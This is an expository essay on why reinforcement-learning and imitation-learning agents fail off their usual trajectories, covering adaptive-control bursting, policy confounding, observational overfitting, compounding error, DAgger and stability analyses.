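Control engineers ran into a similar problem decades ago. An *adaptive controller* estimates a machine's properties while running it, and uses the estimates to choose its next action. The estimates are reliable only if the signals keep varying enough to determine every unknown parameter, a condition called *persistency of excitation*. But a controller that works well holds the machine steady, which removes that variation. *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) showed that, with several well-known estimation algorithms, such a system can suddenly burst into erratic behaviour and then settle again.

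Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, gives an example with a single unknown parameter. The output y of the real process follows

y(t + 1) = θ₀ y(t) + a + u(t),

where u is the controller's action. The controller's model leaves out the constant a. It therefore sets u(t) = −θ̂ y(t) + y₀, where θ̂ is its estimate of θ₀ and y₀ is the target for the output.

Let θ₀ = 1.5, a = 0.9 and the target be 1. The system can settle with the output exactly on target and the estimate at 2.4 instead of 1.5. While the output stays at 1, the controller can observe only the total effect, 1.5 + 0.9 = 2.4, and its model assigns all of it to θ₀. If the output varied, the two parts would be easy to tell apart, because only one of them grows with y.

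The wrong estimate does no harm until something disturbs the output and the controller overcorrects. With the estimate held at 2.4, each deviation is 90 per cent as large as the last and has the opposite sign, so the deviations die out slowly. If a were 1.1, the estimate that keeps the output on target would be 2.6. Each deviation would then be 10 per cent larger than the last, and the output would burst away from the target. At large outputs, θ₀y is much larger than a, so the swings pull the estimate back towards 1.5. The output settles, the estimate starts to drift again, and the cycle can repeat.

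Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, lists bursting among the unexpected instabilities that gave practitioners good reason to distrust adaptive control. Steady signals are one possible cause, but Åström also shows that sensor noise can produce bursts when the adaptation feeds it into the controller's parameters.

The pendulum agent had a similar problem. Once it behaved well, it stopped collecting the data that would have exposed its errors, and the errors became visible only when it left its usual path. In both cases, the errors grew because learning continued.

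### When broader data make control worse

de Bruin and colleagues ran the same experiments on a second task, and there broader data did harm. A steel ball rolls along a short, straight track with four electromagnets underneath, and the agent must bring it to a fixed position by adjusting the currents. Agents that trained only on the latest 50 episodes ended up clearly better than agents that kept everything and favoured badly predicted transitions. When de Bruin and colleagues replaced some of the stored states with random ones, performance dropped significantly. Random actions in states the agent had actually visited were different, and the right proportion of them slightly improved stability and speed of learning.

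Their explanation is that the ball needs very precise control in the few places it goes. The force from each magnet changes sharply with the ball's position, so what the agent learns at one point on the track is of little use at the next. If the networks also have to fit data from everywhere else, they may lose accuracy in those few places. A network with more than 40 times as many parameters made better use of the full data, but both networks did better with only recent data, so a lack of capacity can't be the whole reason.

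The ball started at rest in the same place every time and the target never moved, so "worse" here means worse on the usual path. The experiment doesn't show which agent would have coped better if someone had nudged the ball. De Bruin and colleagues make the related point about sampling that concentrating accuracy where the data are densest makes sense for a controller that will face the same starting states as in training, but less sense for one that has to work across a wider range.

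They think the two tasks differ mainly in how easily a network can generalize across states. The pendulum is symmetrical, so much of what the agent learns about swinging one way also applies to the other, and the network can cover both with little loss of accuracy. Forgetting is also riskier with the pendulum than with the ball, which has no equivalent second route. The reward doesn't favour either direction of swing, so a small change in the networks can make the agent choose the other direction and enter the region it has forgotten.

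The effect of random samples depends on the algorithm about as much as on the task. On the pendulum, random samples helped DDPG but seemed to hurt a DQN that chose among 15 fixed motor voltages. DDPG follows the slope of the critic's estimate, so the critic has to learn how value changes across the whole range of actions. A DQN only needs the best action to have the highest estimate. Learning accurate values for the other actions, in states it may never visit, could use up training time and capacity for little benefit.

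How much variety a task needs in its data can depend on how often the agent acts. When the agent makes more decisions per second, each action is shorter and has a smaller effect, so the learner has more trouble telling good actions from bad ones. Above the usual 50 decisions per second, varied data mattered more for the pendulum, and even the ball task clearly benefited from random actions. Sensor and motor noise made no observable difference to how much variety either task needed.

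## Policy confounding: habits that hold only on the usual path

An agent may fail off its usual path because it has forgotten what to do there or never learned it. It may also fail because it follows a rule that always worked on the path but doesn't work elsewhere. Suau and colleagues attribute such rules to *policy confounding*. When an agent always behaves the same way, two things with no necessary connection can occur together throughout its data, and its network may learn to treat one as a sign of the other.

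One example is an office robot that fetches coffee and makes copies. The quickest way to the coffee machine is a direct corridor, so the robot enters the printer room only when someone has asked for copies, and it learns to make a copy whenever it is there. When something blocks the corridor, the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with a copy nobody asked for. This is a failure of out-of-trajectory generalization, because the route was always available but the robot did not normally take it to get coffee.

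### The Frozen T-Maze

Suau and colleagues' main example is a small maze. In the starting cell, the agent sees a green or purple signal, and it must reach the goal of that colour at the far end. The reward is +1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong goal, and −0.1 for each step. After the first cell, the agent sees only its location but keeps a record of its recent observations.

An agent that wanders about the maze has to remember the signal. But each goal has several shortest routes, and an agent may settle on one that goes up immediately after a green signal and one that goes down immediately after a purple signal. If these two routes share no cell after the start, the agent can tell the colour from its location, so it can forget the signal after its first move and still reach the right goal every time.

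The test version of the maze has a patch of ice in the middle that makes an agent on the upper route slide to the lower one, and vice versa. An agent that still uses the signal can walk to the right goal from there, but one that goes by location alone walks to the wrong goal.

The training task may do little to discourage this habit. Suppose random actions put the agent on the wrong route in a fraction q of episodes. In those episodes, ignoring the signal turns a reward of 1 into a penalty of 1, so the habit lowers the average reward by about 2q. That is 0.2 when q is 0.1, 0.02 when q is 0.01, and zero when the agent never takes the wrong route.

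### When fewer observations are enough

To make this precise, Suau and colleagues treat a state as a set of variables. In the maze, these are all the locations, actions and signals so far. A *state representation* Φ keeps some of the variables and drops the rest. It is *Markov* if the variables it keeps are enough to predict the reward and the next representation, for every state and action:

R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a) and P(Φ(s′) | s, a) = P(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a).

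The initial signal and the current location together meet this condition in the maze. They are also *minimal*, because removing either one would make the predictions fail.

A *π-Markov* representation has to meet the same two conditions only for the states that policy π visits and the actions it takes there. For an agent with two separate routes, location alone is π-Markov from the second step onwards. Suau and colleagues prove that every policy has a π-Markov representation with no more variables than a minimal Markov one, and sometimes fewer.

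A policy π confounds a representation if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of the next representation. The left side is the reward that accompanies these values when the agent follows its policy. The *do-operator* on the right comes from the study of cause and effect. It stands for reaching into the system and setting the variables by hand, which brings in every state that shares those values, whether or not the policy ever visits it. In the agent's own experience, the green goal always pays 1. If someone placed the agent on the green goal without checking the signal, it might receive 1 or −1.

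Theorem 1 of the paper shows that if a π-Markov representation uses only some of the variables in a minimal Markov representation, then the policy has confounded it. The proof is by contradiction. Without confounding, predictions that are right in the visited states would also be right in every other state with the same values of those variables. The smaller representation would then be Markov everywhere, which is impossible because every variable in a minimal Markov representation is necessary.

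The theorem shows that a misleading shortcut exists, but not that a network will take it. On the usual path, a network that uses both signal and location earns as much reward as one that takes the shortcut. A table with a separate entry for every state would avoid the problem. Suau and colleagues expect the danger to begin once an agent commits to one policy, because its network can then stop using other variables that mattered earlier.

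### Tests in three grid worlds

Suau and colleagues trained DQN and PPO agents in the Frozen T-Maze and two other small worlds, with ten random seeds for each.

In *Key2Door*, the agent has to collect a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. It sees only its location, so to know whether it has the key, it must remember where it has been. In training, it always starts near the key and has it by the time it approaches the door. In the test, it starts close to the door, without the key.

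*Diversion* requires no memory. The agent sees eight binary digits, seven for its column and one for its row. The best route stays in the top row, so the row digit never changes along it. In the test, a diversion sign forces the agent into the bottom row.

PPO's return in the test versions rose early in training, then fell as the agent settled on a particular trajectory. The agent had therefore gained some ability off that path, then lost it despite being trained with a small entropy bonus. DQN still performed optimally in both the training and test versions long after it had converged.

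PPO and DQN differ in many ways, so this comparison can't show that the data caused the difference. Changing the size of DQN's replay buffer is a better test. With room for 100,000 transitions, DQN still performed well on the ice. With room for 10,000, its test return declined after the exploratory data left the buffer. Buffer size also mattered in the other two worlds. The runs seem to have lasted about 100,000 steps, in which case the larger buffer never discarded anything, and its protection might not last through longer training.

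Random actions helped in some cases. DQN with the small buffer could still handle the ice when ε ended at 0.1 instead of 0. PPO's test return also held up when the environment replaced 20 per cent of its actions with random ones. These changes helped in Diversion too, but not in Key2Door.

This is probably because random actions hardly ever produce the situation in the test. Suau later calculated figures for a slightly different Key2Door, in which the agent starts on square 2 and the door lies just past square 6. The agent can reach square 6 without the key only by making at least four moves in the wrong direction. There are two actions, so half of the random replacements happen to be right, and a policy with 20 per cent random actions is wrong about 10 per cent of the time. At that rate, the agent has the key on 99.9 per cent of its visits to square 6. In the T-Maze, a couple of stray steps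 can be enough to change routes.

The test score could also fall because the network had deteriorated off the path. To check whether the network had stopped using the signal, Suau and colleagues took the recent observations that PPO received in each cell and changed only the signal, from green to purple. They then compared the network's action probabilities for the two versions using the *KL divergence*, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical.

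Before training, the signal had almost no influence anywhere. After 10,000 steps, it had a strong influence in the top right cell, close to the goals. That influence had weakened by 30,000 steps and was gone by 100,000, while the signal had become increasingly important in the starting cell. Policy confounding predicts this pattern, since the agent still needs the signal to choose a route but can then rely on its location. The pattern is stronger evidence for the mechanism than the test scores are.

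### Reading the clock

Besides leading the agent to drop a variable it needs, as in the T-Maze, a policy can make a useless variable look sufficient. Suau and colleagues describe a grid world in which the agent walks from a fixed start to a goal that gives a reward of 1, avoiding pink cells that each carry a penalty of 0.1. It sees its location and the number of steps so far. With no randomness in the world or the policy, the agent is always in the same place at any given step, so it can choose its actions from the step count alone. If it were delayed by one step, it would make its next turn one cell too early and might walk onto the pink cells.

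Atari games allow the same trick. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) explains that, in the standard emulator, almost every game starts in the same state and responds identically to the same sequence of actions. An agent can therefore score well by memorising a good sequence and ignoring the screen. The paper demonstrates this with an algorithm called the Brute, which builds a tree of everything it has tried, follows the best trajectory found so far and occasionally takes a random action in search of a better one. In Space Invaders it averaged 1,432 points, about twice as many as the deep Q-learning agent DQN. The Brute's scores fell sharply when the games sometimes repeated the agent's previous action, while DQN's barely changed. DQN evidently did not depend on memorised sequences in these games, even though they would have worked in the standard emulator.

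Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents playing Sonic the Hedgehog relied on the game's timer. They trained the agents on 47 levels, rewarding them for moving to the right, and tested them on 11 others. *Saliency maps*, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the scoreboard, including its timer, and background objects such as clouds. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the training target of 5,000 points.

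Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training improved scores on the new levels, but only by about 10 per cent. One network's average rose from 1,052 to 1,141 and another's from 1,130 to 1,250, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs.

Suau and colleagues attribute the agent's use of both the timer and the clouds to policy confounding, but the explanation fits the timer better. The timer indicates the character's position only if the agent plays a level the same way each time, so more varied play would weaken the connection. The clouds scroll backwards as the character advances, so they show how far it has come regardless of how it got there. An agent could explore the training levels thoroughly and still learn to rely on the clouds, then make mistakes in a new level with a different background.

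Song and colleagues use the term *observational overfitting* for reliance on observation features that don't carry over to other levels. To isolate it, they kept the task fixed and changed only what the agent saw. Each observation had two parts, both computed from the true state. The rule for computing one part was the same in every level, while the rule for the other changed between levels. Within any one level, the agent could therefore rely fully on either part.

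In a linear control task with a single training level, a controller can put weight α on the first part of its observation and 1 − α on the second. Every α performs equally well in that level, but only α = 1 works in others. Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent does not remove the unwanted component in a simplified one-step version of the task. In experiments with the full task, adding layers or widening them narrowed the gap between training and test performance, even though the controller remained linear and could not represent any new functions.

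When narrow data allow several rules to fit equally well, including bad ones, the network's design can influence which rule it learns. In another experiment, Song and colleagues showed networks only the part of the observation that changed between levels, so the networks could succeed only by memorising. The smallest of three image networks could memorise 30 levels, while the largest, which generalised best in other tests, could not memorise even two.

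### Confounding that hides a better policy

The habits so far have been harmless on the usual path. In a maze from *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025), a related problem keeps the agent from improving even in the environment it trains in. The agent starts each run by entering one of two branches at random, usually the upper one. Each branch is a corridor of five cells, where every move to the right earns a reward of 1. In the last cell the agent can also go up, which brings a bonus in the upper branch and a severe penalty in the lower one.

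Suppose the lower branch comes up one time in ten. Ignoring discounting, going up is worth 5 in the upper branch and −95 in the lower one. While the agent always goes right, the two last cells have the same value, so training doesn't push its network to tell them apart. If the network represents them identically, the average value of going up is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 95 = −5. Going right then appears better, so training still doesn't push the agent to learn the difference between the cells.

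PPO, learning from images of the maze, merged the two cells, and its return stayed at about 4.8. DeepSPI, an algorithm proposed by Delgrange and colleagues, kept the cells distinct, learned to go up only in the upper branch, and reached a return of about 8. It extends PPO by learning to predict rewards and next states, and it penalizes prediction errors within PPO's limit on how far each update should move the policy. DeepSPI also outscored PPO overall on 57 Atari games with added randomness, but that comparison did not test recovery from unfamiliar positions.

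### Giving rare experience more weight

Suau's 2025 paper considers a change to the learning rule that leaves the agent's exploration alone. When a policy gradient agent tries an action, it adjusts the probability of that action in proportion to some weight. The weight can be Q(s, a) or the *advantage*,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. Researchers normally use advantages because subtracting V makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. Suau argues that it also makes policy confounding less likely.

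Suppose the agent's network represents a state only by Φ(s), such as its location. Its value estimate V(Φ(s)) is then an average over all the states that share that location, weighted by how often the policy visits them. Let p be the share of those visits that involve one particular state and action, and let Q̃ be the average return of all the others. The overall average is pQ + (1 − p)Q̃, and subtracting it from Q gives

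A = (1 − p)(Q − Q̃).

This is Theorem 1 of the 2025 paper. The factor 1 − p gets closer to 0 as a combination of state and action becomes more common, so only rare combinations keep nearly their full weight.

Suau works through a numerical example using a version of Key2Door in which the agent can see whether it has the key. The table shows the weights for moving right from square 6 when the network uses only the agent's location. Moving right opens the door and earns 1 if the agent has the key, and earns nothing otherwise.

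| How often the policy picks the best action | Visits to square 6 with the key | Q with key | Q without key | Advantage with key | Advantage without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 1 | 0 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 1 | 0 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1 | 0 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

With Q as the weight, each visit with the key pushes the agent at full strength towards going right. A visit without the key has a weight of 0, so the agent learns nothing from its mistake. With advantages, the push from visits with the key almost disappears as the policy improves, and the rare mistake strongly discourages going right.

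Since the average update is the same in both cases, the difference can matter only because agents learn from limited samples. If a batch of training data contains no visit to square 6 without the key, reweighting the batch cannot add one. But an update with a weight of 0.006 hardly changes the network, so the network is more likely to retain what it had already learned about arriving without the key. The advantage may therefore help partly by preventing the forgetting caused by repeated training on the same experience.

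Suau trained PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler policy gradient method, in all three grid worlds with ten seeds each. Agents trained on Q values did poorly in the test versions, while agents trained on advantages did well in both training and testing. The KL measurements followed the same pattern. In Diversion, the agent trained on Q values was ignoring the row digit after 10,000 steps, and in the T-Maze it eventually ignored the signal everywhere except the starting cell. The agents trained on advantages kept using the digit and the signal.

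Another possible explanation for the T-Maze result is that training on advantages kept the agent's behaviour varied. The Q-trained agent settled on one route for each colour, while the agent trained on advantages kept using several. If routes for different colours overlap, the agent can't infer the signal from its location and has to remember it. Advantages are near 0 when several actions are equally good, so they give the agent little reason to prefer one. Positive Q values reinforce whichever action the agent happens to try, much like the badly chosen baseline that Chung and colleagues studied.

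Larger batches are another way to include rare cases. They improved the Q-trained agents' test performance in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the T-Maze. Suau points out that the batches might have to be far larger in some environments, and sees no good reason not to use advantages instead.

These results seem to conflict with the first paper, where PPO failed all three tests although it uses advantages by default. Suau hypothesizes that PPO loses the benefit because most implementations *normalize* the advantages in each batch, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

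A batch might contain only visits to square 6 with the key, under the policy that picks the best action 90 per cent of the time. Moving right has an advantage of 0.006 and moving left has an advantage of −0.044. With nine moves right for every move left, the mean advantage is 0.001 and the standard deviation is 0.015. Normalization raises the advantage of moving right from 0.006 to about 0.33, an increase of more than fifty times. The common case therefore produces large updates again in batches that contain no rare case to counteract them.

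In Key2Door, PPO did badly in the test with normalization and well without it, which supports the hypothesis. This is still only indirect evidence about what caused the first paper's failures, because the second paper also used a higher learning rate and changed some details of the environments.

The theorem assumes that the agent estimates Q at least partly from the returns it receives. If a network estimated Q from the same reduced representation, the result would no longer hold in this form. Suau also warns that using advantages doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn the true causes of reward.

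### Evidence from larger systems

Suau and colleagues designed the toy environments in both papers to expose the problem. They do not establish how common it is in realistic tasks, and they say they have no complete solution. Noise can help, but too much of it can change which policy is best.

Drone racing offers some evidence from a more demanding task. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) examined PPO policies that had each trained on a single track. Each policy receives the relative positions of the next two gates, so it could learn to steer by them on any track. When the researchers added a gate on the path that one trained drone already followed, the drone cleared it without needing to change course, but then became unstable and crashed. On an unfamiliar track, another drone turned the wrong way at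 the first gate because its training track had required that turn.

Green and colleagues conclude that these policies had effectively memorised one trajectory. The drones' estimates of future reward are consistent with this. A drone trained on one track gave high estimates only in a single narrow corridor through the gate, while a drone trained on many tracks gave them across a broader region.

Policy confounding could explain part of this behaviour, but so could the fixed layout of the training track. The gates always come in the same order, however the drone flies, so certain gate positions always require the same turn. The extra gate also produces observations that could never have occurred on the original track, so the crash is not purely a failure of out-of-trajectory generalization. Moving a drone slightly off its usual path on the original track would be a more direct test of policy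 confounding.

The evidence from agents that plan with a learned model of their environment is similarly ambiguous. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) examines MuZero, which uses such a model to search through possible future actions. The model was poor at evaluating policies it had not seen in training, which limited how much planning could improve the agent's behaviour. Suau cites this as evidence of policy confounding, but a lack of data about other policies could produce the same result.

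Delgrange et al. give an example of how this kind of error could mislead a planner. The agent rarely visits a region where every action loses reward, and its model wrongly predicts a reward of 20 there. A planner that relied on the model would head straight for that region. MuZero is partly protected because its search favours actions to which its current policy already gives high probability, and He et al. found that the model is more accurate for those actions.

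## How a small deviation grows

The third claim is that small deviations grow and take an agent to states where it acts badly. Whether this happens depends on both the policy and the system it controls.

### Keeping one number near zero

Suppose the state is a single number x, the distance from a target, and each step changes it to

x′ = 1.2x + u,

where u is the agent's action. If the agent does nothing, the distance grows by 20 per cent a step, much as a broomstick balanced on end tips faster the further it leans. In training, the agent never strayed more than 0.1 from the target. Within that range it learned u = −0.7x, which gives x′ = 0.5x, so a deviation of 0.09 halves at every step.

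The training data don't determine what the policy does beyond 0.1. The table compares three possibilities.

| Policy's output beyond 0.1 | Starting at 0.11 | Starting at 0.3 | Starting at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | passes 1 after 13 steps | passes 1 after 7 steps | passes 1 after 6 steps |
| Same as at 0.1, which is −0.07 | back within 0.1 after 1 step | back after 9 steps | passes 1 after 15 steps |
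| Still −0.7x | back after 1 step | back after 2 steps | back after 2 steps |

The second policy recovers from any deviation below 0.35. At 0.35, the system adds 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07 to the deviation per step and the policy removes the same amount. All three policies behave identically on the training data and earn the same return there, so the difference in recovery comes entirely from how they extrapolate.

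Whether a deviation grows depends just as much on the system. If the factor were 0.8 instead of 1.2, a deviation of 0.11 would shrink to 0.088 in one step, so even the policy that outputs zero would recover.

Repeated pushes can also add up. Within the trained range, the policy halves each deviation before the next push arrives, so pushes of size d can move x at most d + d/2 + d/4 + … = 2d from the target. Pushes of up to 0.05 per step therefore never take the agent out of the trained range. Three pushes of 0.06 in the same direction take it to 0.105, which is outside that range, and the policy that outputs zero there can't bring it back.

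If the motor's largest possible action were 0.2, no policy could recover from a distance of more than 1, so a failure from that far away would not count as brittleness.

### One mistake leads to the next

*Compounding error* happens when one mistake leads to states where further mistakes are more likely. Its best-known analysis comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, treats recordings of the expert as ordinary labelled examples. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a vicious cycle in which a mistake changes the learner's next input and takes it away from the states the expert visited. The learner has never learned how to get back to them.

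*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse a learner can do than the expert it imitates, and this bound grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. Let ε be the learner's chance of choosing a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. The learner's expected total loss then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

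A short argument gives this bound. Until its first mistake, the learner is in the same states as the expert would be. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t, the learner's error rate on the expert's states at that step. From then on, the learner pays at most 1 per step for at most T steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

extra cost ≤ T(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) = T × Tε = T²ε.

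With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10. If mistakes had no effect on later states, the extra loss would be at most Tε = 0.1. The loss can reach 10 if all the errors fall on the first step, because the learner then goes wrong immediately in one run out of ten and may lose all 100 steps. If errors are equally likely at every step and no mistake can be undone, the average loss is about 5.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The first policy learns from the expert's own runs. That policy then acts, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. A new policy is trained on all the examples collected so far, and the cycle repeats.

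Apart from a constant term, the bound for DAgger is uTε, where ε measures errors on the states that the learned policies visit, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always undo a mistake with an added loss of 5, the bound in the example falls from 10 to 0.5. If some mistakes can't be undone, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to T²ε. It may also be harder to keep ε at 0.001, because the learner has to match the expert in many more states.

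Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space. A person demonstrated the steering, and the learner steered a kart moving at a fixed speed. With behaviour cloning, extra laps of demonstration did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained little about recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart never fell off after 15 rounds of training, each one lap long.

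In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The behaviour-cloned player often got stuck up against an obstacle, a position the expert was never in. DAgger's players got stuck there too at first, but they learned to jump from the expert's labels. They eventually travelled about 3,000 units per stage, and the average stage was about 4,250 units long.

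These experiments support the fourth claim as well as the third, at least for imitation. With the same type of controller, more data of the old kind didn't help, but data from the learner's own mistakes did.

### An agent that trains on its own states

A reinforcement learning agent's everyday errors lead only to states already in its training data. Once the agent has converged, the cycle of growing deviation therefore starts only when something external pushes it off its usual path.

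After such a push, the agent is in much the same position as an imitator that has just made its first mistake, so we can reuse the calculation with ε as the chance of a push at each step. If an episode has 100 steps and ε is 0.001, about one episode in ten includes a push. The average loss per episode is about 5 if the agent never recovers and loses 1 at each later step, but only 0.5 if it recovers and loses a total of 5 per push.

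DAgger has two advantages over an ordinary reinforcement learning agent here. Its dataset keeps the states in which early policies made mistakes, whereas an on-policy agent discards them and may forget what it learned there. An expert also supplies the right action in each of these states, so DAgger doesn't have to learn to recover by trial and error, as a reinforcement learning agent does.

### Stable systems and unstable policies

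One objection to the third claim is that many systems damp deviations on their own. A hanging pendulum, for example, comes to rest after a push. If most systems were like this, a policy might act badly for a few steps off its usual path without doing harm.

Control theorists have a precise definition for a strong form of this property. Consider two runs of the same system, one with states x and actions u, the other with states y and actions v. The system is *exponentially incrementally stable* if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that

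|x_{t+1} − y_{t+1}| ≤ Cρ^t |x₁ − y₁| + C Σ ρ^{t−k} |u_k − v_k|,

where the sum runs over the steps k from 1 to t. Both a difference in the starting state and the effect of any past difference in action then fade over time. The system x′ = 0.8x + u meets this condition with C = 1 and ρ = 0.8, while x′ = 1.2x + u does not meet it for any C and ρ.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that even this much stability may not be enough. They considered systems that are stable both on their own and under the control of a smooth, deterministic expert. The learner sees only demonstrations and doesn't know the system's dynamics. On some of these tasks, it can match the expert's actions in the demonstrations very closely. But if its policy is smooth and has no memory, and any randomness is the same in every state, its error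 when acting can be larger than its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows like 1.05^H, up to a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. For scale, 1.05^100 is about 130.

The T²ε bound doesn't rule this out, because ε is how often the learner's action differs from the expert's. Differences can be rare if there are only a few actions to choose from. But a learner that outputs a motor torque is nearly always off by a tiny amount, so ε is close to 1 and the bound is useless.

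The proof uses two systems that look the same in the demonstrations. Each has a state with two parts, p and q. In the demonstrations that matter here, q varies but p is always 0, and both experts act identically. Suppose the learner copies this behaviour and responds to any deviation in p with the action ap. For one choice of the constants in the proof, p then changes as follows:

- in the first system, p′ = (1.2 + a)p;
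- in the second system, p′ = (−0.95 + a)p.

Deviations shrink in the first system only if a is between −2.2 and −0.2, and in the second only if a is between −0.05 and 1.95. No value of a satisfies both conditions, and the demonstrations don't show which system the learner is in. The best compromise, a = −0.125, makes deviations grow by 7.5% per step in both systems. A small error elsewhere in the task is enough to start this growth.

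Both systems would settle down if the learner did nothing. In the first, p is stable without control input only because of the way it interacts with q, and the expert's response to q cancels that interaction. The expert compensates by also responding to p, but the demonstrations never show this. The learner therefore copies only the response to q, which makes the system unstable.

In simulations of a system built this way, policies trained by behaviour cloning performed worse when run in the simulation as training went on, even though their error on held-out demonstrations kept falling. Purely random actions caused larger errors at first, but these errors did not accumulate, and over longer runs random actions outperformed every learned policy.

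Simchowitz and colleagues proved a harsher result for systems that are unstable on their own, where the growth factor is 2^H for any algorithm that learns only from demonstrations. An error of 0.001 that doubles at each step exceeds 1 after 10 steps, while the same error growing by 5 per cent a step takes 142 steps.

They also found conditions under which errors stay small. If the system and the learned policy are stable together, the cost when acting is at most

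C(2 + L) / (1 − ρ)

times the total error on the demonstrations, where L measures how sharply the policy's action can change with the state. With C = 1, L = 1 and ρ = 0.9, this factor is 30, no matter how long the task lasts. Growth is also limited if the expert's states are spread widely enough, even when the system is unstable without the expert.

These results show that narrow data can make deviations grow in a system that would otherwise damp them. But they apply only to learners that cannot interact with the system. A reinforcement learning agent could discover from a few trials which of the two systems it was in, if it ever explored with p away from 0. Simchowitz and colleagues leave open how much such interaction helps.

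### Action chunks and noisy demonstrations

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two ways to prevent this growth. One is *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out without checking the state in between. This can help when the system is stable on its own but the policy makes it unstable.

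Suppose the system is x′ = 0.8x + u and the policy has wrongly learned u = 0.3x. If it chooses one action at a time, every deviation grows by 10 per cent a step. Suppose instead that it plans a chunk of five actions together, wrongly assuming that each will halve the deviation. Starting from x = 1, it plans 0.3, 0.15, 0.075, 0.0375 and 0.01875. The deviation goes from 1 to 1.1, 1.03, 0.90, 0.76 and 0.62, because the planned actions fade and the system's own damping takes over. A chunk of two actions would be too short, because the deviation would end at 1.03, above where it started.

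Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a stable system, if chunks are above a certain length, the policy's error when it acts is at most a constant multiple of its error on the demonstrations, however long the task is. The proof assumes that the policy's plan would be stable if its own predictions were right. In experiments with a simulated robot arm that had to hang up a tool, carrying out slightly longer chunks greatly improved the success rate. Predicting longer chunks without carrying them out in full had much less effect.

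The arm was suited to chunking because it had a low-level controller that kept moving it towards the policy's target position. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, performed very badly with chunking. In an unstable system, a deviation keeps growing until the policy next observes the state. In x′ = 1.2x + u, for example, a deviation grows to about 2.5 times its original size over five steps.

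The other method, *noise injection*, suits unstable systems. It adds random noise to the expert's actions during a demonstration, so the recording shows how the expert recovers. In the one-dimensional example, an expert who always used u = −0.7x would normally stay near 0 and provide no data beyond 0.1. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each action would put x beyond 0.1 about 8 per cent of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.01, x would almost never get there.

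The recordings must contain the action the expert intended, without the noise. When Zhang and colleagues trained a HalfCheetah policy on the noisy actions instead, it performed extremely badly. They also recommend keeping some demonstrations without noise, since noise shifts the expert away from the path the learner should follow. They prove that with an equal mix of the two kinds, and provided that the system and policies are smooth, the error when acting is at most proportional to the error on the demonstrations times the length of the task. The error then grows at most linearly with the task's length rather than exponentially.

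The noise moves the system furthest in the directions where action errors have the largest effect, so the recordings contain the most data where the learner most needs it. The noise therefore doesn't need to cover every direction equally. In the HalfCheetah experiments, sufficiently strong noise worked about as well as DAgger, even though the expert supplied all the data before training began.

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017), an earlier method, adjusts the noise to resemble the trained policy's errors. When people taught a real robot to grasp objects in clutter, it performed on average 62 per cent better than behaviour cloning. In simulated tasks such as Humanoid, it reduced the supervisor's reward during training by only 5 per cent. DAgger has to let poor policies act to collect their mistakes, and those policies received 80 per cent less reward than the supervisor.

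### Measuring growth in trained agents

*Lyapunov exponents* measure how fast small deviations grow in a system that is already running. If two runs start a tiny distance δ₀ apart and are δ_t apart after t steps, the largest exponent is

λ = (1/t) ln(δ_t / δ₀),

in the limit of very small δ₀ and very large t. Deviations grow if λ is positive and shrink if it is negative. In the one-dimensional example, λ is ln 0.5 = −0.69 within the trained range. Beyond it, the policy that outputs zero has a local growth rate of ln 1.2 = 0.18.

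Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these exponents for agents trained with SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, which learns a model of its environment. They trained three agents with each algorithm on each of seven simulated control tasks and followed deviations of 0.0001 over 1,000 steps.

On the three simplest tasks, where the agent moves a point mass or balances a pole on a cart, deviations died out under SAC and TD3. On the four tasks with walking or running robots, they grew under all three algorithms. When no controller acted, λ was 0 on every task, so the growth came from the policies' interaction with the robots. The table gives the results for Dreamer V3, and its last column is for a version that penalises unpredictable behaviour. The maximum reward is 1,000.

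| Task | Reward | λ | Steps for a deviation to double | λ with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 870 | 0.033 | 21 | −0.028 |
| Cartpole Balance | 979 | 0.025 | 28 | 0.023 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 781 | 0.015 | 47 | 0.024 |
| Walker Stand | 973 | 0.169 | 4 | 0.065 |
| Walker Walk | 949 | 0.161 | 4 | 0.141 |
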